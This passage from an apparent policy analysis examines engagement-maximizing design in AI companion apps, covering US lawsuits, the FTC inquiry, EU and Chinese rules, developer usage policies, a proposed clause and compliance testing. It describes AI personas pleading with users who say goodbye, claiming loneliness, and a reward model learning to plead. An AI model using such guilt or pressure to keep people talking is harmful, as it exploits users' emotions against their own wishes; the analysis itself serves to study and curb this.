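Garcia sued Google as an alleged "component part manufacturer", meaning a company that supplies part of a defective product. According to Winston & Strawn, she alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, provided infrastructure essential to running it, and "substantially participated in integrating its models" into it. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

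The ruling on Google, which Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called historic in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, probably has less bearing on ordinary API sales than that description suggests. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the companies' complicated history. Character.AI's technology began inside Google, its makers left to start a separate company, and Google later licensed the technology and hired key engineers back. A developer that sells API access to anyone with a credit card has usually done nothing to integrate its model into a particular companion app.

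A developer that helped an operator tune its model for retention would look more like Google as Garcia described it. That gives developers a legal reason to stay out of an operator's design decisions, but no clear reason to forbid harmful ones.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders asking about engagement to seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond. The first subject it listed was how companies that offer AI companions "monetize user engagement". The FTC also asked about age restrictions and how the companies process what users write.

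The companies' answers to the FTC's orders could show whether they measure how retention tactics affect users, which outside researchers can rarely find out. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders required the companies to provide information but did not restrict how they designed chatbots. They also concerned companion products that the recipients offer themselves, so the answers would not necessarily reveal what OpenAI or Google knows about companions that other businesses build on its models.

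## The European Union and China: laws on manipulation and dependence

The US state laws on engagement protect only minors, but the European Union and China have rules that protect adults too. The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, but only if significant harm is at least likely, and an app that merely pressures users to keep talking may never cause that much harm. China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, deal more directly with how an operator designs an AI companion and whether users can easily leave it. In autumn 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two more laws that would also regulate design.

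### What the AI Act bans

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act might apply to a companion app. They have applied since February 2, 2025, and cover anyone who puts on the market, puts into service or uses a prohibited AI system, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has four elements:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
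- the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), has three:

- the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation;
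- this has the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behavior;
- it causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Only the first ban requires impaired decision-making, so the second is easier to apply to a user who understands what the app is doing and still can't stop. But the second protects fewer people. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a social or economic situation, so loneliness alone does not obviously qualify.

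The requirement to show significant harm is the main obstacle in both cases, as it is under Microsoft's code. A minute's delay at bedtime would not be significant. But under the recitals, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could add up a year of lost sleep and neglected friends. It would then have to show that the app caused the harm, and existing studies of heavy use can't separate cause from effect.

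The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission does not consider the discomfort of quitting significant harm. Its examples involving children are closer to companion apps. One is a game that gives children unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Another is a system whose human-like emotional replies give children an unhealthy attachment to it. If the invented companion app admitted ten-year-olds, its random rewards and claims of loneliness would resemble these examples.

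The guidelines are not binding, and authorities must assess each case separately. It is not clear that any authority has yet applied either ban to a companion app. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that Italy's €5 million fine over Replika was for breaking data protection law. An authority can prove that an app failed to check its users' ages much more easily than it can prove that a persona distorted their behavior. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependence "feeble".

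### How Anthropic's clause differs

Anthropic's ban on techniques that impair decision-making closely resembles Article 5(1)(a). Anthropic may well have borrowed the wording, since its clause took effect in June 2024, about two weeks after EU governments gave the Act final approval. Anthropic's separate rule against exploiting people names the same three grounds as Article 5(1)(b).

However, Anthropic left out several elements of the EU ban on manipulation. Its clause does not require significant harm or proof that someone made a decision they would otherwise have avoided. It also does not require the distortion to be "material" or the impairment to be "appreciable". As written, the clause therefore forbids Anthropic's customers to do things that the EU allows.

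The EU ban is broader in one respect, because it can apply when a system distorts people's behavior even if nobody intended that effect. Suppose an operator trains a reward model to prolong conversations, and the model learns to favor replies that plead with users to stay. The operator could tell Anthropic that it never set out to distort anyone's behavior. That defense would be weaker in the EU, although the operator could still argue that the pleading was not "purposefully" manipulative.

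### The proposed laws on addictive design

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found in May that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The Commission has since proposed the KIDS Act (September 17) and the Digital Fairness Act (November 11). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

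Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states could change both, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices, which dates from before the rise of apps that compete for attention. Its Article 17 would let adults switch off four kinds of feature, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026):

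- content that plays automatically or continues without regular breaks;
- notifications unconnected to the user's own activity;
- rewards for using the service at set times or more often;
- features that simulate relationships between people.

The right would apply if the business intended its design to encourage "compulsive or excessive use" or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. The proposal does not define those words, but National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* suggests that a company's own data may settle whether it met this test. A company that tested and refined a feature to increase the time users spend, much as Chai does, could hardly claim that it did not foresee the result. Courts and regulators could also order a business to provide evidence of how a practice works and how it affects consumers, and could hold a refusal against it. That evidence might include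 the company's A/B tests.

The list fits companion apps awkwardly, because a user who switched off everything that simulated a relationship would lose most of what the app offers. The rule on rewards seems to be aimed at daily bonuses and streaks, so it might not cover rewards given at random. The EU proposal limits random rewards separately, but only those that people pay for, such as "loot boxes" in video games.

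Article 10 might do more to stop AI personas from pressing users to stay when they say goodbye. It would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" under the proposal. A plea to stay five more minutes could therefore break the rule even if the user paid nothing. Under the proposal, personal circumstances can also make someone vulnerable, which would help a recently widowed user more than the AI Act's short list of vulnerabilities does. A court would still have to decide whether a persona's words are part of an "interface".

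Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a test based on "excessive" use might classify books and television as addictive. The first objection has some force for the notifications and random rewards in companion apps, which remain untested. The second is weaker because, although a novel can be hard to put down, its text doesn't change when the reader is about to stop reading.

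Some members of the European Parliament want stricter rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called offering only an opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, objected that an "off" switch in the settings leaves the responsibility with users when the design undermines their ability to choose. Dependence strengthens this objection, since the people most attached to a companion are probably the least likely to switch it off.

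### Companions and children in the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act would regulate AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would also have to assess the risks before launch, and all but very small companies would have to monitor them afterwards.

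This wording mentions dependence explicitly and requires neither deception nor an impaired decision. But a provider would have to predict which features will make a child dependent, and Roeingh doubts that anyone can say clearly where ordinary attachment ends. A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old may also react very differently to the same feature.

By default, a chatbot could not use information about a minor from earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Without that exception, a chatbot could miss a warning because it could not use a child's suicidal remarks from the day before. Little evidence supports the restriction itself or California's similar rule.

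For companions and general chatbots, the KIDS Act's rules on addictive design for minors would replace those in the Digital Fairness Act, according to National Law Review. Adults would still have to rely on the Digital Fairness Act and its switches.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services on December 27, 2025. It adopted the final version with four other government bodies on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15, according to Digital Policy Alert. One common English translation of their title is the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services.

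The Measures apply to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication (from the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The draft covered "emotional interaction" without requiring it to be continuing. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary by two lawyers (贾 and 龙, 2026), had said that this term might need clarifying. The final version is narrower and also leaves out customer service bots, according to Latham & Watkins.

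Four parts of the draft dealt with engagement:

- **Design goals.** Providers could not make it a goal to replace users' social contact, control them psychologically or induce addiction and dependence. They also had to be able to warn of dependence and guide users toward emotional boundaries.
- **Reminders.** After two hours of continuous use, the provider had to prompt the user to take a break.
- **Exit.** A provider of emotional companionship had to offer an easy way out and could not stop users from leaving. If a user asked to leave with a button or a keyword, the service had to end promptly.
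- **Minors.** Children needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. Guardians could review how a child used the service, block particular characters, and limit time and spending.

The final Measures address the same concerns. Article 10 contains a design requirement, and Article 19 requires a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them. Latham & Watkins also lists extra protection for minors and the elderly, and measures against addiction.

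The draft's ban on certain design goals came closer to prohibiting engagement-maximizing design than any of the usage policies compared earlier. It protected adults and did not require proof of harm, but it depended on the provider's intent. Companies are more likely to write "improve day-30 retention" than "induce dependence" in a planning document, and a regulator would have to decide whether the two amount to the same thing. The rules on reminders and exit are easier to enforce because an inspector can test the product directly, for example by typing "good night" and checking how it responds.

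The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. This could help someone in trouble, but it requires the company to watch its users' moods closely, and the company could use what it learns to time its messages.

Chinese commentators have criticized the final Measures as too vague. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a law journal article on regulating these services more precisely, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the Measures need to define their main concepts better and make clearer which companies they regulate. They also find the criteria for vulnerable groups too simple and would consider a user's mental state, since a 35-year-old with severe depression may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old.

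The Measures may also apply to foreign companies. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft was not limited to Chinese companies, so it could be read to cover a foreign company that offers a companion to people in China.

### The invented app in the EU and China

The table applies these rules to the adults-only companion app. The China column follows the draft's wording, which gives more detail on design goals and exit.

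| What the app does | AI Act, Article 5 (in force) | Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pleads when the user says goodbye | Allowed, unless significant harm is likely | Arguably a manipulative interface | Probably forbidden, because the service must end when the user asks |
| (b) Messages users who have been away | Allowed | Users could switch off messages unconnected to their own activity | Allowed, unless the goal is to induce dependence |
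| (c) Gives rewards at unpredictable times | Allowed, unless significant harm is likely | Unclear | Forbidden if the goal is to induce addiction |
| (d) Says that it is lonely without the user | Allowed, unless significant harm is likely | Users could switch it off as a simulated relationship | Forbidden if the goal is to induce dependence |

The results under EU and Chinese law differ most when the persona pleads with a user to stay at bedtime. In the EU today, the operator could point out that users lose only a few minutes. In China, that would not matter, because the user has asked to leave. The operator might answer that "time for bed" is only a remark and that the user can close the app at any time, but an inspector would probably be unconvinced if the system prompt told the persona to plead at every goodbye.

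The message about the job interview is the hardest to classify. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the operator could argue that the message concerns the user's own activity, because the user brought up the interview. In China, the same message might be ordinary friendliness or part of a plan to make the user dependent, and it would take the operator's other records to tell which.

### Who is responsible, the developer or the operator

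The AI Act's bans would fall mainly on the operator. A company that sells an AI system under its own name is usually that system's "provider", even if it uses another developer's model. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a model offered through an API is only one component of a companion app built on it. The model's developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, it is the provider of both the model and the system.

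In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless expects companies that supply AI systems to rule out prohibited practices in their terms of use and to build in reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A developer could meet the first expectation by copying Article 5 into its usage policy, without forbidding engagement-maximizing design that falls short of significant harm.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to businesses that deal with consumers, wherever they are based, but not to those that sell only to other businesses. It would therefore not cover a developer's API sales, though Legal 500 expects software suppliers to face pressure to help their customers comply. An operator might, for instance, ask a developer for a version of its model that can stop acting like a friend when the user flips the switch.

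That may be hard for the operator to arrange alone, because some of the warmth comes from the model. Roeingh notes that the KIDS Act's article on companions does not expressly address how companies train their models. Yet Kirk and colleagues found that the typical model released in 2025 already showed relationship-seeking behavior toward users. An operator could be responsible for preventing dependence that partly results from the developer's choices.

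Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that China's Measures hold the service provider liable for violations. The operator of a companion app is clearly a provider, but it is less clear whether the company that supplies its model is one too. China's 2023 rules on generative AI expressly count companies that offer services through an API as providers, so a regulator might do the same under the Measures. 董 and 汪 propose to resolve this by giving direct and indirect providers different duties. The operator could then be responsible for notifications and for how the app responds to goodbyes, which it controls, and the developer for how readily its model encourages dependence.

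## Why usage policies rarely name engagement design, and whether they should

Lawmakers and regulators in California, the EU and China have drafted rules on engagement design, so such a rule can be written. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cohere have not put one in their usage policies. None of them is known to have explained why, so any explanation is partly a guess, though some fit the evidence better than others. The case for adding a narrow rule is fairly strong.

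### What the policies share and where they differ

All five companies set some design rules for operators, such as when to disclose that a chatbot is an AI or when to involve a human in a decision, so they evidently don't object to such rules in principle. OpenAI's public objections to Project December and the Kumma bear concerned what the bots said or might say, not how attached people might become to them.

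OpenAI's and Anthropic's general clauses come closer to covering engagement design than Google's, because they ban manipulation while Google's ban only deception.

Usage policies rarely name engagement design, but this cannot be because nobody thought of a rule on it. OpenAI restricted friendship bots in 2021, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now train their models not to encourage unhealthy reliance. Both companies discuss dependence at some length in documents that describe how a model should behave, but not in the rules for their customers.

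### Why the policies leave it out

Usage policies rarely name engagement design probably in part because it is hard to detect. Much of it shows only over weeks and in data that the operator holds. OpenAI calls risk that becomes clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. OpenAI's work on that problem so far covers only self-harm and harm to others.

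Developers also keep operators' data for a limited time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, unless it needs them longer to enforce its policy or comply with the law. Under agreements with some customers, Anthropic stores even less, mainly the results of its safety classifiers.

But a developer could detect some tactics from a single day of an operator's traffic. To check whether an app pleads with users to stay every time they leave, the developer could pick out the conversations in which people said good night and count the pleas. It needs weeks of data, or the operator's own records, mainly to find out how an app times its notifications and rewards and whether its users become dependent.

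There is good evidence that parts of engagement design are hard to detect, but it is only an inference that usage policies omit engagement design for this reason. Developers also write other rules that they can't easily enforce, such as OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling.

Operators can see much more, as Luke Whiting and Max Ockner found with a chatbot they built on Anthropic's API in late 2024. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes several personas they created on Instagram, including a math tutor and a life coach. Anyone could chat for free at first, but after a certain number of messages the bot sent a link to pay a few dollars to continue.

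The most promising persona was a tarot reader called Iris Winter. As thousands of messages arrived, the founders noticed that some users were close to homelessness or had thoughts of self-harm, and that a small group chatted with the bot incessantly. They decided to shut it down. The two founders had no research team and spotted the possible overuse by looking at their own product. They had a financial reason to ignore it, since the people who talked the most were the ones who reached the payment link. One story can't show how often operators notice such problems, especially since founders who notice and carry on are unlikely to tell a journalist.

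A second explanation is that developers write usage policies partly to avoid legal and public penalties. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the three goals behind its Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model to have, similarly includes reputational, legal, political and financial harm to the company among the harms the model should weigh. Both documents are about models, so they don't prove that the same concern shaped the usage policies. But a company that worries about its reputation when training a model probably also does so when writing a contract.

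Enforcement fits this explanation too. OpenAI punished the maker of the explicit teddy bear, but no developer is known to have punished the makers of the clingy toys. The risk of legal penalties cannot explain every rule, however. Anthropic bans needless cruelty to its models, though no court is likely to fine it for allowing such cruelty.

A more cynical explanation is that developers earn more when an app keeps people talking, because they usually charge operators for the amount of text a model reads and writes. There is no direct evidence that this incentive influenced the policies, and for some companies it looks small. Tunguz (2025), an investor, published figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes operators' requests to many companies' models. In November 2025, role-play made up 10% of the use of Anthropic's models there, compared with 60% for programming. Role-play was the largest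 use of Google's models, at 25%.

Those figures cover only one service, and role-play includes games and fiction as well as companions. A ban on pleading would also cost developers much less revenue than a ban on companions. Anthropic already gives up whatever it could earn from erotic chats. Developers may worry more that a vague rule would scare off ordinary customers, such as the makers of language apps, but this too is an inference.

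Finally, dependence is hard to define. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether the company's models gave desirable responses, so even experts often disagree. But that range covers responses about suicide and other mental health problems as well as emotional reliance, and developers ban encouragement of suicide anyway. They also ban "manipulation" without defining it. A rule could avoid much of the problem by describing what an operator does, such as pleading with people who want to leave, instead of the state of mind it may produce.

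Penalties are probably the best explanation, because they account for both which rules are detailed and which are missing. The policies are most specific about material that would cause a scandal or a prosecution, especially sexual material involving children. If this is right, developers will probably start to name engagement design as the new state laws take effect and more lawsuits reach the courts, beginning with rules for minors.

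### The case for an explicit rule

The argument for naming engagement design in usage policies has five premises:

1. Some ways of keeping people on an app work against what those people want.
2. General bans on manipulation do not make this clear enough to operators.
3. Training the model does not solve the problem by itself.
4. Enough operators would obey a rule to make it worthwhile.
5. Developers need not wait for legislators.

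Each of these is open to challenge.

Some ways of keeping people on an app work against what those people want. The best evidence is the study of goodbyes, in which people stayed longer without enjoying it more. One objection is that adults may choose companionship, and that a company has no business deciding which relationships are good for them. This is a strong argument against banning AI friends or lovers, particularly for people who have few alternatives, but it gives little support for letting an app plead with someone who has just said good night, because that person has already chosen to leave and the pleading is meant to change their mind.

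One useful test, from Anthropic's constitution, is whether a person would endorse their reliance on an AI after reflecting on it. Many people who talk to an AI companion every evening would. Some would also endorse a jealous or needy character if they had asked for one. A sensible rule would therefore let users request such a character but stop operators from imposing it on everyone.

The evidence does not support going much further. A rule against "maximizing engagement" would treat open questions, such as the effects of random rewards and warm personas, as settled.

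**General bans on manipulation do not make this clear enough to operators.** A developer might reply that its general clause already covers the worst tactics and can be applied to new ones. OpenAI could point to its Model Spec, which commits it to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This commitment covers every deployment, including operators' apps, and it supports the broad reading of OpenAI's ban on manipulation. But an operator should not have to search a document about model behavior to find out what its own contract means.

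OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued for explicit rules elsewhere. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the boundaries lie. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules for its model, but it accepts that rules make violations easier to identify and don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them. It thinks rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation. Arguably, an operator's judgment may not be robust enough when its income rises with every extra hour of conversation.

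Anthropic has already written some of the text that a rule on engagement design would need. Its constitution defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", and gives creating false urgency and exploiting emotions as examples. Anthropic could copy this into its usage policy almost unchanged.

One risk of a specific rule is that operators may assume any tactic it leaves out is allowed. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the general ban and listing specific tactics as examples.

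**Training the model does not solve the problem by itself.** One objection is that a well-trained model will refuse to be clingy, whatever the operator wants. The "Respect real-world ties" section of OpenAI's Model Spec, which operators cannot override, bars the model from entering a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones, and from escalating emotional closeness unprompted. Anthropic lets operators turn on "relationship personas" for companion apps, within the bounds of honesty, but they may not direct the model to manipulate users against their own interests. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80% in ChatGPT's traffic. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired responses in difficult conversations.

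These results are valuable, and training has an advantage over any contract because it can affect every message. But OpenAI measured the 80% reduction in its own product, where no operator was telling the model to plead. Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behavior. OpenAI says its own models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

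Even a perfectly trained model couldn't prevent all engagement-maximizing design, because it has access only to the current interaction. An operator could still choose the most engaging of several good replies, as Chai did, or time the model's greetings to reach people who have just tried to quit.

OpenAI's two documents are also mismatched. OpenAI makes a rule non-overridable only when it considers the rule necessary across a broad range of operators and users, and respect for human relationships is one of these rules. An operator who read only the usage policy would not know this, and might spend months building a persona that the model is trained not to play. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's constitution, arguing that it gives too little detail about the implications for developers and end users.

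**Enough operators would obey a rule to make it worthwhile.** Operators who disliked the rule could still move to open-weight models, as many makers of role-play apps already have. The main source on this shift is *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that passed through OpenRouter. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* gives role-play's share as 52%, apparently among open-weight models. Companion products do not need the most capable models, and FoloToy's bear already offered a choice of suppliers.

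But data from the same service show that many operators have not moved. Role-play made up a quarter of the traffic to Google's models in November 2025, compared with the 18% that Tunguz gives for Qwen, Alibaba's family of mostly open-weight models. These are shares of each company's own traffic, so they don't show which company handled more role-play in total. The figures still show that plenty of people pay for a closed model when free ones exist, presumably because they prefer its quality or don't want to run servers. Most of them would probably stay even if the developer banned chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye.

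If developers banned engagement-maximizing design, the operators most determined to keep people hooked would be the most likely to switch to a model they can download and run themselves. Nobody outside the app would then be checking the messages for encouragement of suicide. Every other rule in these policies has the same drawback, and developers still ban fraud even though fraudsters can download a model.

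**Developers need not wait for legislators.** Elected legislatures do have a better claim than a technology company to decide how adults may spend their free time. They can also compel companies to produce evidence, give injured users a right to sue, and regulate apps built on open-weight models. A usage policy does none of this, and a company can drop a rule without a debate, as OpenAI did with its restrictions on friendship bots.

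American laws on engagement nevertheless leave out adults, whom California's deleted clause would have covered. Free-speech objections to such laws are also much weaker against a private contract, because the First Amendment restricts governments. Developers already make moral decisions about adults' private lives when they ban erotic or romantic chatbots. A rule that lets people end a conversation intrudes less than either ban, and a developer could revise it within weeks if it went wrong.

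The premises support a rule about a few specific practices reasonably well. They would not justify a general ban on trying to make a product engaging, because the evidence is too limited and too many good products would violate the ban.

### A candidate clause

The following text is an illustration. No developer has adopted it.

> **Letting people leave.** These rules apply to consumer products that converse with people. When a user says they want to stop using the product, it must let them. It may say goodbye, but it may not use guilt, claims of distress, threats or withheld information to keep them. The product may message absent users only if they have agreed to this and can easily switch it off, and the messages may not suggest that a character is suffering because the user is away. An operator that tunes replies, rewards or notifications to increase time spent or return visits must tell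 us what it optimizes for, check whether users are glad of the time they spend, and act if many are not. Users may ask for fiction in which characters behave differently, but the rule on leaving still applies when they want to stop using the product itself.

The clause bans the tactics with the strongest evidence against them and only requires operators to disclose and study the rest. The table shows how the clause would apply to five products, four of which are new examples.

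| Product | What the clause would forbid | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The invented companion app | Pleading at bedtime; notifications that say the persona is lonely | The message about the job interview, if the user has agreed to messages; random rewards, if the operator reports and studies them |
| A language course with streaks | A notification that the mascot is crying because the user missed a lesson | Streaks, and a plain reminder that one is about to end |
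| A character in a fantasy game | A plea when the player tries to quit the game | A plea when the player's character leaves the village |
| A companion for isolated older people | Telling someone that it will be sad all night if they go | A call every morning; a reminder about tablets before they go |
| A therapy exercise app | Telling someone that they are letting their therapist down by stopping | Saying truthfully that an exercise works better if they finish it |

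The clause works fairly well for the invented app but leaves a gap. If the persona remarks mid-conversation that the days are long when nobody comes by, the first rule does not apply because the user has not tried to leave. Banning every claim of loneliness would close the gap, but it would also forbid many sad characters in fiction. It is probably better to allow a single remark and apply the general ban on manipulation to an operator whose persona repeats it every evening.

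The clause may be too strict for the language course. Few adults believe that a cartoon mascot is really crying, and the worst result may be an extra Spanish lesson. The operator could easily rewrite the notification, but a developer that did not want to look silly might limit the second rule to products that offer an ongoing relationship.

The rule would be hard to apply to the game character by reading messages alone, because "Please don't go" looks the same whether the player is closing the app or walking to the next village. The operator of a clingy companion might also call its app a game. A reviewer would have to try the product and see what happens when someone presses the exit button or says plainly that they want to stop playing.

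The other two products reveal a mistake in the draft. If an older person stops answering, a companion that says "I'm worried about you, are you all right?" may be doing what the family bought it to do. If someone using a therapy app types "I can't do this anymore, goodbye", it would be terrible for the app to wish them a pleasant evening. The clause needs another sentence: "Nothing here prevents a product from checking that a person is safe or directing them to help." An operator could abuse that exception by having its persona express worry to every user, so the exception should cover only cases where the product has a specific reason for concern.

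The requirement to check whether users are glad of the time they spend would matter most for the older people's companion. Its operator could ask users every few months how they feel about the calls and whether they see more or fewer people than before. Such a survey would not prove that the companion caused any change, but it might reveal the kind of overuse that Whiting and Ockner noticed. OpenAI already tries to keep use of ChatGPT balanced by showing break reminders during long sessions.

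### How a developer could check compliance

A developer has at least four ways to check whether operators follow such a clause. They differ most in whether they can show what happens outside the messages.

| Method | Pleas at goodbye | Messages to absent users | Random rewards | Claims of loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling API traffic | Yes | The wording but not the timing | Hardly | Yes |
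| Asking what the operator optimizes for | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | If the operator is honest | Only indirectly |
| Scripted tests of the finished app | Yes | If testers keep accounts for weeks | With many accounts | Yes |
| Auditing code and records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The easiest first step would be for developers to ask operators what they optimize for. At sign-up, they could ask which measures an operator uses to choose between versions of its product, and whether it trains a reward model on its users' behavior. An operator could lie, but the developer could then end the contract over the false answer without having to prove manipulation. Answering might also help an honest company notice if all its measures are forms of time spent.

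Scripted tests are better evidence because they show what an app actually does. The best-known similar test is *DarkBench* (2025), which looks for "dark patterns", or design that steers people against their own interests. *DarkBench* gave 14 models the same set of prompts and had other AI models judge the 9,240 responses. One category, user retention, covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user. Meta's Llama 3 70B showed this pattern in 97% of the relevant conversations. Across all categories, the rate of dark patterns ranged from 30% to 61% depending on the model.

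Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The method would also need changes before anyone could use it to enforce the clause. *DarkBench* took a single response to each prompt and tested models without an operator's persona, notifications or rewards. Its retention category also measures friendliness rather than how a model responds when users try to leave, so a polite companion that let people go at once might still fail.

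The audit in the study of goodbyes is a closer match, and a developer could repeat it with little effort. Suppose an app responds to 30% of goodbyes with a plea to stay. If the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing at least one plea in 20 scripted conversations is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%. If the rate is only 5%, the probability falls to 64%, but 200 conversations would make detection almost certain.

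The tests would be less reliable against an operator trying to hide something. An app could behave well for new accounts and start pleading with users to stay after two weeks, when most testers would have left. Testers would therefore need some older accounts that looked like real users' accounts. They would also need human reviewers for borderline replies, since a judge model may fail to distinguish warmth from pressure.

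Developers already have the tools to write such tests. *SpecEval* uses software to turn written guidelines into test cases, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Both evaluate models, so a developer would have to run similar tests on its customers' apps, with each operator's persona active.

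Only an audit could reliably show how an operator schedules its rewards or chooses its notifications. An auditor would read the relevant code and A/B test results, and ask what the company did when a change increased time spent but made users less satisfied. Audits are expensive and intrusive, and would be excessive for a two-person startup. A developer could test every companion app it supplies with scripted goodbyes, and audit only the largest apps, those that fail the tests, and those whose operators report no measure of success except time spent and return visits.
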